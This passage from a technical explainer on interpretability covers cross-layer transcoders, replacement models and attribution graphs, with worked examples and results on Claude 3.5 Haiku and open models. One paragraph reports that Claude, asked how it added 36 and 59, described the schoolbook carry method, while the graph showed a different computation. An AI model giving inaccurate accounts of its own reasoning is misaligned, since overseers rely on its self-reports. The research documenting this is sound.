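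The finding makes the decoder lengths from 2024 weaker evidence that several layers form a feature together. It matters less for circuit tracing, because reading a concept from one layer may be enough when the concept persists in the residual stream. A CLT feature reads from only one layer by design, so its functional coherence would always be 1, however many layers it writes to.

### The cross-layer transcoder

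Ameisen and colleagues divide a CLT's features among the model's layers. A feature i that belongs to layer r reads the residual stream xʳ just as an ordinary transcoder feature does:

fᵢ = JumpReLU(eᵢ · xʳ)

It has a separate decoder vector dᵢᵐ for every layer m from r to the last. The prediction for the MLP output yᵐ is the sum of what all features from that layer and earlier ones write to it:

ŷᵐ = Σ fᵢ dᵢᵐ, over all features i with r ≤ m

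Training minimizes the total reconstruction error

Σₘ ‖yᵐ − ŷᵐ‖²

together with the tanh penalty given earlier.

Take a model with two layers and a residual stream of two numbers, and ignore normalization. The stream starts at (2, 0). Feature A reads the first number at layer 1, so its activation is 2. Its decoder vectors are (0, 1) for layer 1 and (0, 0.5) for layer 2. Feature B reads at layer 2, where an attention head has brought in information from an earlier token that gives B an activation of 3. B has a single decoder vector, (1, 0). The CLT predicts these MLP outputs:

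ŷ¹ = 2 × (0, 1) = (0, 2)

ŷ² = 2 × (0, 0.5) + 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 1)

If the real outputs are (0, 2) and (3.2, 1), the total reconstruction error is 0.2² = 0.04.

The penalty pushes the CLT toward using one feature for both layers. A's decoder vectors, joined end to end, are (0, 1, 0, 0.5), which has a length of about 1.12. If the penalty's constant c is 1, the penalty for A is λ tanh(2.24), or about 0.98λ. Two features that each did A's work in one layer would have a total penalty of λ tanh(2) + λ tanh(1), or about 1.73λ. The crosscoder loss given earlier adds up the lengths of the decoder vectors, so its penalty would be the same in both cases, with 2λ(1 + 0.5) = 3λ for one feature and 2λ + 1λ = 3λ for two.

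Links between features work as they do for ordinary transcoders, except that a later feature t can read several of an earlier feature's outputs at once. Through the residual stream, feature s contributes

fₛ × (Σₘ dₛᵐ) · eₜ

to the pre-activation of t, where the sum runs from the layer of s to the last layer before t. In a third layer, a feature that reads the second number would receive 2 × (1 + 0.5) = 3 from A through a single link. With a separate transcoder for each layer, part of that would have to pass through another feature in layer 2.

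Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The decoder vectors account for most of the extra resources needed for training. In a 36-layer model, a feature in the first layer has 36 decoder vectors and a feature in the last layer has one, for an average of 18.5.

Some CLT features write mainly to one or a few layers, and others write strongly all the way to the last layer, but Ameisen and colleagues found that most fall in between. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured the spread in two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Features that didn't resemble a single neuron generally had more than 80% of their squared decoder length in layers after the one they read from. An even spread would give roughly the same result, since a feature that wrote equally to Gemma's last eight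 layers, starting with its own, would have 88% in later layers. A group of late-layer features whose encoder vectors matched a neuron's had only about half in later layers, so features that copy neurons seem to write more to their own layer.

A more recent CLT shows how much a model's last layers can rely on earlier features. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained one on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. For each token, it keeps the 360 strongest features across all layers. That is an average of ten per layer, but layer 3 averaged 13.8 and the last layer only 0.9. Each feature counts once toward the 360 no matter how many layers it writes to, which favours features that start in early layers.

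Dividing the active features unevenly among layers left 27.1% of the variance unexplained on average, compared with 27.6% for a CLT with exactly ten active features in each layer. The CLT had moved most of its features out of the last nine layers, and reconstruction became worse there but improved in the first 27. Zhuo and colleagues consider this a good tradeoff overall, but features from much earlier layers have to account for more of what the last layers do.

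### Shorter paths, and what they hide

Merging repeated features shortens the chain of steps a person has to read. Ameisen and colleagues measured the average number of links on paths from the prompt's tokens to the model's output, giving more influential paths more weight. They report an average of 2.3 for a CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders (PLTs), each with 10 million features in total.

Much of the difference came from amplification. In one example, the model had to complete the capital-to-country analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The PLT graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT graph replaced them all with features in layer 1. A reader could then trace the mention of Copenhagen directly to the steps that use it, without deciding which features in the chain meant the same thing.

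A shorter chain is also less likely to have a gap. If one PLT lacks its Copenhagen feature, a researcher can't trace the later features back to the prompt. Suppose each of seven PLTs had a 90% chance of containing the right feature, independently of the others. The full chain would be present only 48% of the time.

These advantages have more to do with the graph than with the accuracy of the predictions. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that CLTs and PLTs behaved very similarly when they replaced MLP layers in an image classifier. The paper favors CLTs because they show how much each layer contributes to each later one.

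The drawback is that a CLT graph has a different causal structure from the model. In the PLT graph for the same prompt, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and features for the city and the country then strengthened each other through several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues write that if the interaction also happens in the original model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful there. The PLT graph alone doesn't prove that it does, since PLTs can also misrepresent how a layer works.

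Lindsey and colleagues had warned of this problem in October 2024, writing that the causal description a crosscoder provides "likely differs from that of the underlying model." They described each move, from neurons to SAE or transcoder features and then to crosscoders, as a step further from the model itself. But they thought it quite plausible that a simpler description would be worth the loss of faithfulness.

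Feature A in the two-layer example shows how a CLT can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong about the cause. A writes 2 to the second number at layer 1 and 1 at layer 2. In one model, both MLP layers compute their outputs from the first number, so A describes them correctly. In another, layer 2 reads the second number and adds half its value. Both models produce the same MLP outputs on this input, so the CLT has the same loss for both.

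The two models behave differently if a researcher removes layer 1's output. The stream entering layer 2 is then (2, 0) instead of (2, 2). The model that reads the first number still adds 1 at layer 2, while the model that amplifies the second number adds nothing. The CLT predicts 1 for both models because A's activation was set at layer 1, before the change.

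## Building a replacement model and checking its output

Researchers train a CLT on activations from the original model, whose MLP layers keep running during training. A harder test is to replace those layers with the CLT's outputs. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model.

### Running a model without its MLP layers

The replacement model keeps the original's embeddings, attention layers and unembedding. At each MLP layer, the CLT reads the residual stream and adds its prediction to the stream in place of the MLP output. The attention heads recompute their patterns from the altered stream.

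The CLT trains only on the original model's activations. In the replacement model, every layer after the first receives a residual stream that already includes earlier reconstruction errors, so the features' inputs differ from the training data.

Ameisen and colleagues report these results for their largest CLTs:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
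| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Normalized reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Active features per token (L0) | 88 | 235 |

The 88 active features are the total across all layers, or about five per layer. If the errors are squared, like the training loss, then the square root of 0.115 is 0.34, so the error vector is typically about a third as long as the output vector. For Haiku, it is nearly half as long.

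The researchers checked the output by comparing the replacement model's most likely next token with the original model's. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the tokens matched on 50% of the test prompts. This figure doesn't apply to Haiku, whose CLT has almost twice the error.

### What the 50% figure measures

The test prompts are short passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, with the books left out. Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicts correctly but with less than 80% confidence. In one passage, the model has to predict "summer" after "stay and work in her lab over the". Since the original model is right on every test token, the replacement model is also right whenever it matches the original.

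The limit on confidence removes easy tokens. If the original model gives its two leading tokens probabilities of 99% and 1%, their logits differ by ln(99/1), or about 4.6, and the replacement model picks the wrong one only if its errors reduce that difference by more than 4.6. If the probabilities are 45% and 40%, the logits differ by only 0.12, and an error about 40 times smaller can change which token ranks first.

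Ordinary text contains many tokens that a model predicts with near certainty, and including them would raise the match. Including the many tokens that the model gets wrong, often because it is unsure, would probably lower it. The match on ordinary text could therefore be higher or lower than 50%. Readers could easily mistake the 50% for an estimate for ordinary text when they see it in a short summary. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the match as about 50% of prompts from the Pile.

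The figure also doesn't mean that the CLT explains half of the model's computation. One missing feature can change the answer even when every other step is correct, which is why Ameisen and colleagues call this a "hard" evaluation. The replacement model can also reach the same token as the original by different steps. Still, a random guess from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens would almost never match, so the features must carry much of the information that the MLP layers supply.

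### Comparison with PLTs and neurons

The match improved as the dictionaries grew, and CLTs did better than PLTs with the same total number of features. Both did much better than a baseline that kept the original model's neurons but set those below an activation threshold to zero. A high threshold leaves only strongly active neurons, which are easier to interpret. But at the threshold where neurons were about as interpretable as learned features, zeroing the neurons below it damaged the model's predictions far more than using a PLT or CLT did.

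This baseline used neurons without further training. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* repeated the test on Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the most active neurons in each layer, and also found that they did badly. Their reconstruction error was above 100%, which is worse than always predicting the average output. With the trained linear correction described earlier, the neurons did better than transcoders on predictions but not on reconstruction error.

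The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because their correction was trained directly to keep the output probabilities close to the original model's, while transcoders usually learn only to match MLP outputs. The result shows that the 2025 baseline understated what neurons can do, but not that corrected neurons would beat a CLT, since the transcoders tested were PLTs. Adding more trained terms to the neuron version further reduced its reconstruction error but didn't improve its predictions.

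### Why errors compound

An error in one layer changes the input to every later layer. Suppose a number in the residual stream starts at 1, and each MLP layer adds half of its current value. Over three layers, it grows to 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375. If transcoders replace the MLP layers and their outputs are always 10% too small, each adds 0.45 times the current value, and the number grows to only 1.45, 2.10 and 3.05.

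The third transcoder's output is 10% too small for the input it receives. That input is also too small, so the output is 16% below what the original third layer adds. After 17 such layers, the number would be 44% too low.

A small error can turn off a later feature by pushing a number below the feature's threshold. If the feature activates only when the number exceeds 3.2, it is active at 3.375 and inactive at 3.05. Everything that depends on the feature then changes. The altered stream can also make an attention head take information from the wrong token.

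Real errors point in many directions and partly cancel, so they don't necessarily grow this steadily. CLTs may also accumulate less error than PLTs, because a CLT feature in an early layer reads the residual stream before many errors have built up, then writes to later layers without reading it again.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a way to separate a layer's own error from the errors passed on by earlier layers. Researchers can replace all the MLP layers and give each encoder either the clean stream from the original model or the stream with accumulated errors, or they can replace one layer at a time. A dictionary that exactly reproduced each MLP layer's computation would give similar results in all three tests. In the example, clean inputs would give a final value of 3.14 instead of 3.05, so compounding accounts for about a quarter of the total shortfall. The 50% match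 comes from the test with accumulated errors.

### An exact match on one prompt

A model that gives a different answer half the time is a poor stand-in for explaining the original's answers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trace circuits in a local replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators. A normalization denominator is the number that the model divides the residual vector by before a layer reads it.
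2. Replace the MLP layers with the CLT.
3. At each layer and token position, subtract the CLT's output from the recorded MLP output, and add the difference back as a constant.
4. Fix the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values.

Each constant from step 3 becomes an error node. The 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so a ten-token prompt gives 17 × 10 = 170 error nodes. An error node affects later features and the output, but nothing in the local replacement model affects it.

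Adding the errors back makes every activation and logit match the original exactly. The first MLP layer receives the same input as before, and the CLT's output plus the error equals the recorded output, so the next layer also receives the same input. This repeats through the last layer. In the three-layer example, the errors are 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1125, and adding them brings the final value back to 3.375.

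Step 4 isn't needed for this match. If the residual stream is the same as in the original, the attention heads and normalization would compute the same values anyway. Step 4 fixes those values to keep the effects between features linear. Suppose normalization divides a vector by its length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If a feature adds 3 to the first number, the vector becomes (6, 4), which normalizes to about (0.83, 0.55). The second number falls even though the feature added nothing to it. With the denominator fixed at 5, the result is (1.2, 0.8), and only the first number changes.

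The local replacement model is a large network specific to one prompt. Its units are the active features at every token position, connected by the linear links described earlier. The error nodes act like biases, and the only nonlinear steps left are the features' thresholds.

The exact match is not evidence that the CLT works the same way as the model, because any CLT would produce it. Even a CLT that always outputs zero would match exactly, since the error nodes would then contain the entire MLP outputs. The difference appears only when the input changes. The table gives the final value in the three-layer example for starting values of 1 and 2. In both cases, the local versions use the errors recorded for a starting value of 1.

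| Version | Start at 1 | Start at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.38 | 6.75 |
| Replacement model | 3.05 | 6.10 |
| Local replacement model | 3.38 | 6.42 |
| Local replacement model with an empty transcoder | 3.38 | 4.38 |

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used the same construction with PLTs to study whether Qwen-3 models plan words in advance. Hanna and Ameisen note that a local replacement model behaves identically to the original only on the given input, because the errors are specific to that input. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and departs from it further away.

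A real prompt can come close to the empty case. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with much of the text scrambled, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes. The local replacement model reproduced the refusal exactly, but the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features behind it. They think the CLT probably did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text.

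### What a CLT costs to train

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train CLTs for two open Gemma 2 models. They expressed it in hours on one H100, an Nvidia processor widely used for AI, running at half its maximum speed.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | about 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | about 3,844 |

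The larger run takes about 18 times as much compute. It has 2.5 times as many features and three times as many tokens, which together account for a factor of 7.5. Most of the rest comes from the model, which has more layers to write to and longer vectors.

Comparing CLTs and PLTs with equal numbers of features doesn't account for the much greater compute that CLTs need. In the 18-layer model, a CLT feature has one encoder vector and an average of nine decoder vectors, while a PLT feature has one of each. Processing a token with a 2-million-feature CLT takes as much compute as using PLTs with about 10 million features. CLTs also need more communication between processors, because each processor computes part of the prediction for every layer and these parts must be added together.

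Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others. Each CLT feature takes more compute to train, but a CLT makes up for this by needing far fewer features to reach a given level of performance. This comparison favors CLTs less strongly than the one at equal size, and the researchers accept that another group might reasonably prefer PLTs if they were easier to build.

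CLTs could require less computation, since most of the decoder's work is multiplying inactive features by zero. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that skipping this work could in principle reduce computation by a factor of up to half the number of layers, but they hadn't tried it. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that skips it once few enough features are active. Skipping becomes faster below roughly 100 active features, and a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B fell below 100 about a third of the way through training.

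That CLT had about a million features and took 136 H100 hours (17 hours on eight H100s) to train on 300 million tokens. Scaling the Gemma 2 2B estimate down to the same numbers of features and tokens gives about 33 H100 hours, and adjusting for the smaller model would lower that further. Training can evidently take several times as much compute as such estimates suggest. The recorded activations for this run would also have taken up about 20 terabytes of storage without compression.

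### Later measurements on open models

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that store facts about a user between conversations, reports a much higher match than 50%. It tested PLTs on Qwen-3 models that had to extract facts, decide how to update the stored ones, and answer questions from them. The replacement model's top token matched the original's on 98.7% of prompts for the models with 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, and on 97.3% for those with 4 billion and 8 billion.

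The Qwen-3 transcoders and Anthropic's CLT were tested on different kinds of text, so these figures don't show that the transcoders are about twice as good. The Qwen-3 test used 50 prompts for each of the three tasks, so 98.7% corresponds to 148 matches out of 150. Each prompt ended partway through an answer in a fixed format, and in the updating task the next token had to begin ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. A model is likely to be much more certain on these prompts than on Pile passages chosen because its confidence was below 80%, and a confident prediction can stay the same despite much larger errors.

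Mao and colleagues also don't say whether they left out the error terms for this test, although they included them when tracing circuits. With the error terms, the match would be exact apart from rounding, so a figure near 100% would give no information about the transcoders. If they left them out, the test suits their purpose well. They had found no circuit for extracting facts in the smallest model and wanted to know whether poor transcoders were the reason. A match on the prompts under study is more relevant to that question than a match on random text.

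Image generators need a different test because they don't predict a next token. *DifFRACT* replaced all 32 MLP layers of FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders, without error terms, and compared the resulting images with the originals on 512 prompts. They were not identical but had much the same content. An image can differ in many small details and still look right, whereas a top-token test counts any change of token as a failure.

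Draye and colleagues report a "replacement score" of about 0.8 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. This means that about 80% of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt through features alone, not error nodes. It doesn't mean that the replacement model's tokens match the original's 80% of the time. The same CLTs explained about 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs.

Reconstruction error is only a proxy for these other measures, so one option is to train for them directly. Ameisen and colleagues had suggested that training a CLT partly on the model's final output might give error nodes less weight, even if the reconstruction error stayed the same. Draye and colleagues tried training directly for the replacement score and found the results unstable and noisy. They give no details of the runs, so the problem may be their training setup or the score itself. *Interpreting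 Language Model Parameters* instead trained PLTs and CLTs to keep next-token probabilities close to the original model's. This training puts less pressure on a CLT to match each layer's output, and Ameisen and colleagues had hoped that matching those outputs would keep the CLT's steps close to the model's own.

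## Computing, pruning and reading an attribution graph

The local replacement model reproduces the original model's output on its prompt, but it has too many parts for anyone to read. An attribution graph shows which of those parts are active and how strongly each one directly affects the others. Researchers compute the graph, cut it down to its most influential parts, and work out what those parts do.

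### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four types of node:

- Embedding nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt.
- Feature nodes stand for active features. A feature that is active on two tokens has two nodes.
- Error nodes stand for the CLT's error at one layer and token position.
- Output nodes stand for the logits of possible next tokens.

Edges lead from embeddings, features and errors to features and outputs. Ameisen and colleagues define the edge from feature s to feature t as the activation of s multiplied by a virtual weight:

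edge = fₛ × wₛₜ

wₛₜ = Σₘ Σₚ (Pₚ dₛᵐ) · eₜ

The first sum runs over the layers m that s writes to before t reads the residual stream. The second runs over the routes p from each of those layers to t. Pₚ is the combined effect of the residual-stream and attention steps along route p. No route passes through another feature, so an edge measures only the direct effect of s on t.

Suppose s has an activation of 4, and the route along the residual stream contributes 0.2 to the virtual weight. A second route goes through an attention head with an attention weight of 0.6. After the head's linear map, the decoder vector has a dot product of 0.5 with eₜ, so this route contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The virtual weight is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

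Embedding and error nodes have no activation or decoder vectors, so their own vectors take the place of fₛdₛᵐ. With attention patterns and normalization fixed, all the edges into a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation:

hₜ = sum of all edges into t

If a feature's pre-activation is 4 and its edge from an embedding is 3, the embedding directly supplies three quarters of it.

As Hanna and Ameisen describe, one backward pass from a node gives all the edges into it. The compute needed to build a graph therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start from the output and compute edges only for the nodes that seem most influential so far.

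### Measuring influence along every path

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, most of which barely affect the output. Direct edges to the output aren't enough to identify the important nodes, because a feature may act entirely through other features.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure influence along all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total entering the same node, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its normalized edges. If A is the matrix of these edges, A² gives the total strength of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, A³ gives the total for three-edge paths, and so on. The total influence is

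B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The second form is the matrix version of the geometric series, and lets a computer find the total in one calculation. The series always ends, because edges only lead forward through the model.

A graph with one embedding, one error node, one feature and one logit shows how this works:

| From | To | Edge | Normalized edge |
|---|---|---|---|
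| Embedding | Feature | 3 | 0.75 |
| Error | Feature | 1 | 0.25 |
| Feature | Logit | 2 | 0.50 |
| Embedding | Logit | 1 | 0.25 |
| Error | Logit | 1 | 0.25 |

The embedding affects the logit directly and through the feature, so its influence is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.625. The error also affects the logit in both ways, and its influence is 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.375. The feature affects the logit only directly, so its influence is 0.50.

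Taking absolute values means that a node can have a lot of influence by suppressing the output. If a graph has several output nodes, each node's influence is an average over them, weighted by their tokens' probabilities.

### Scoring how much the features explain

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. Every path traced back from the output ends at an embedding or an error node, since neither has inputs. The replacement score is the share of paths, weighted by strength, that end at embeddings. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which applies both scores to whole conversations, describes the replacement score as the fraction of end-to-end paths that run entirely through features. Ameisen and colleagues note that this score equals the embeddings' total influence, so the example scores 0.625.

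The completeness score measures the fraction of each node's direct input that comes from features or embeddings. It averages this fraction over all nodes that have inputs, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. In the example, the feature gets 0.75 of its input from the embedding, and the logit gets 0.75 from the feature and the embedding together, so the completeness score is 0.75.

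Completeness gives partial credit, because a feature counts as an explained input even if its own causes are unknown. The replacement score loses something at every step. By these definitions,

1 − replacement = (1 − completeness) × average number of steps back to an embedding or error

In the example, every path takes a first step back from the logit, and half of the influence takes a second step through the feature. So the average is 1.5 steps, and the error's influence is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375.

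This helps explain why CLTs and PLTs can have similar completeness but very different replacement scores. Ameisen and colleagues give the following figures for dictionaries of 10 million features:

| Score | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement | 0.61 | 0.37 |

These figures describe graphs for a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The researchers also plotted average scores for 260 prompts and found that moving from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change in method. Larger dictionaries helped too, but with diminishing returns.

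Scores from very different prompts may not be comparable. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, both scores rose as conversations grew from two turns to six. The cause is unknown. Longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or token embeddings may account for less of the influence.

### Pruning the graph

To make a graph small enough to read, Ameisen and colleagues rank its nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its normalized size by the influence of the node it enters, and keep the top edges that account for about 98% of the total score. They chose both thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary.

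In the four-node example, the three influences add up to 1.5. The embedding and the feature account for 75% of this, and adding the error node would bring the share above 80%, so pruning removes the error node. The remaining graph looks as if the prompt and one feature fully explain the output. When the researchers score a pruned graph, they count everything they removed as error to avoid overstating what the graph explains.

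They show the tradeoff for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% makes the graph more than four times as large and adds 0.17 to its completeness. The default settings typically remove about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. Graphs for longer prompts can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

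### Grouping features by hand

A pruned graph often has several nodes for what looks like one step. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features are active on "Digital". They respond to the word in different letter cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. All three have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one supernode.

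Researchers group features into supernodes by hand to deal with feature splitting. The test with "during" shows why they need to, since no single feature was active on all twelve prompts. Each narrower feature may represent something real, such as a particular kind of context that calls for "during". But a researcher who wants to know why the model chose the word usually needs the general category, and has to assemble it from the narrower features.

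No single rule determines which features belong in a supernode. The researchers group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on what they want to show. They generally want the members to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. A member's main meaning can be unrelated to the group's. In a graph about Michael Jordan, one supernode includes a feature that is more active on "synergy" than on his name, because it helps to represent him on that prompt.

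To compute the edge between two supernodes, the researchers first add up the normalized edges from the source group to each node in the target group. They then average these totals, giving more weight to target nodes that get more of their input from outside their own group.

Grouping makes a graph much easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it takes a lot of work and probably loses information. It also makes mechanisms harder to compare across prompts, because the same category can involve different features in each one. They didn't measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to judge. They tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or their edges, but neither produced all the groupings they needed.

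### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test of whether people can read these graphs correctly, because researchers can check a feature on every problem in a chosen range. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and it answered 95. To see what each feature does, they measured its activation on the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the results on a grid with one number on each axis. A feature for a particular sum appears as a diagonal line, while a feature for particular final digits appears as regularly spaced points.

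The graph has two main kinds of path, which run in parallel:

| Path | Features for the numbers | Lookup feature | Feature for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones digit | One ends in 6, the other in 9 | 6 + 9 | Ends in 5 |
| Magnitude | One is near 36, the other near 60 | About 36 + about 60 | Near 92 |

One path estimates the sum at about 92 and the other determines that it ends in 5, which together give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate only has to be accurate enough to choose the right ten. Ameisen and colleagues divide the magnitude path into a low-precision path and a moderate-precision path. Near the end of the model, the paths combine in a feature for sums ending in 95.

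The lookup features are necessary because a single feature can't recognise a sum directly from its two numbers. Its pre-activation would be p(a) + q(b), a contribution from the first number plus one from the second. Suppose the feature is active whenever this total is positive, and it should respond to sums equal to 5. It must be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so both of these are positive:

p(1) + q(4)

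p(2) + q(3)

Adding them and regrouping the terms gives

[p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

This total is also positive, so at least one of the bracketed parts must be positive. The feature would then be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. An intermediate feature for "6 + 9" avoids the problem because it only has to detect two particular digits together. Several lookup features can then activate one feature for the sum.

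To test the graph, the researchers negated the original activations of the features in each supernode. Negating the features for either number's ones digit suppressed the whole ones-digit path but left the magnitude path mostly intact. Negating the features for either number's approximate size had the opposite effect. Suppressing the "6 + 9" lookup features spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

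The model's new answers partly fit the explanation. When the researchers suppressed the 6 from 36, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9 to get the ones digit. When they suppressed the 9 from 59, adding 6 to 6 in the same way should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for two separate paths than for an exact account of what happens when one digit is missing.

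Ameisen and colleagues found similar structure beyond this one problem. They examined the virtual weights, which don't depend on the prompt, between features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the links made sense given what the features responded to, and together they formed a more general version of the circuit for 36 + 59.

In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude how it had got 95 and compared its explanation with the graph. Claude answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this conversation had the same kinds of features as the graph for the shorter prompt and didn't show that procedure. Claude had described the method taught in schools, which is common in its training data, rather than the one it had used.

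The "6 + 9" feature was also active in text with no addition problem. One example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the final digit of the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the model predicted 1998. The feature therefore seems to represent a reusable step in addition, though the researchers don't know how the model recognises that a citation requires this step.

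### Labelling mistakes that addition revealed

The grids also showed that people can misread features even in a simple task. Before they had the grids, Ameisen and colleagues labelled features by looking at text that activated them. They mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that represents sums ending in 5, because numbers ending in 5 often came next in that text. The two labels describe different steps, and confusing them would hide the lookup that connects the numbers to the sum.

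They also struggled to tell apart features for approximate sums at different levels of precision. Some features seemed to respond only to certain numbers, but those numbers may just have been common in the text.

Most subjects have no grid of all possible inputs for correcting such mistakes. The researchers expect labelling to be much harder for features related to refusing requests, for example, many of which may differ only slightly. A label such as "harmful request" could cover several features that play different roles in the computation.

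### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku could take an intermediate step without writing it down. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it completed it with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

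In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which promote "Austin". In parallel, features for the word "capital" activate features for naming a capital, which also promote "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct link between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers labeled and grouped the features before testing those labels and groups. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it answer with something other than a capital.

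They then replaced the Texas features in the question about Dallas with California features from the same question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence for the intermediate step than suppression alone, because damaging an important part of the model could change the answer for many reasons but would be unlikely to produce the capital of the new state. Swapping in features for places that aren't US states sometimes needed stronger changes, so these features may fit less naturally into the circuit.

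### Automating the grouping

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that labelling and grouping one graph by hand can take one to two hours. Several teams have tried to automate the work, using different evidence to decide which features belong together.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups features by comparing how they respond to a few related prompts. For the Dallas question, these include "A state in the United States is Texas". A feature that always peaks on "Texas" goes into a Texas group, while one that peaks on words such as "is" just before "Austin" goes into a group for saying "Austin". Fixed rules assign the groups, so a researcher can check why each feature is in its group.

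They tested the groups on Gemma 2 2B with swaps like the one from Texas to California. A swap succeeded if the model's continuation included the start of the new answer. As a control, they made the same changes to random features outside the groups, matching the number of features in each layer.

| Task | Swaps tried | Success with groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
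| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Another control used the graph's most influential features, matched to the groups for total influence. It succeeded on only 4.2% of the state swaps, so the influence of their features alone doesn't explain why the groups worked.

The success rates in the table are generous, because Birardi and Paulo counted the best of seven combinations of groups for each swap and searched for a strength that worked. They also searched for the best strength for the random controls and counted the best of three draws, so the gap between the swaps and the controls is convincing for state capitals. The low rate for painters shows that the method doesn't work equally well for every subject.

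The automatic groups are harder to compare with human ones, because only the Dallas graph had human labels. Replacing Texas with each of the 49 other states succeeded 40 times with the automatic groups for Texas and 38 times with the human ones. The automatic method supplied the other states' groups in both cases, so this only partly tested human grouping. The automatic groups also gave higher completeness, 0.83 against 0.70, but they contained 458 features, compared with 21 in the human groups.

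In three of the four tasks, intervening on random features suppressed the original answer more than intervening on the labelled groups did, though it rarely produced the intended new answer. A drop in the original answer is therefore weak evidence that a group has the right label.

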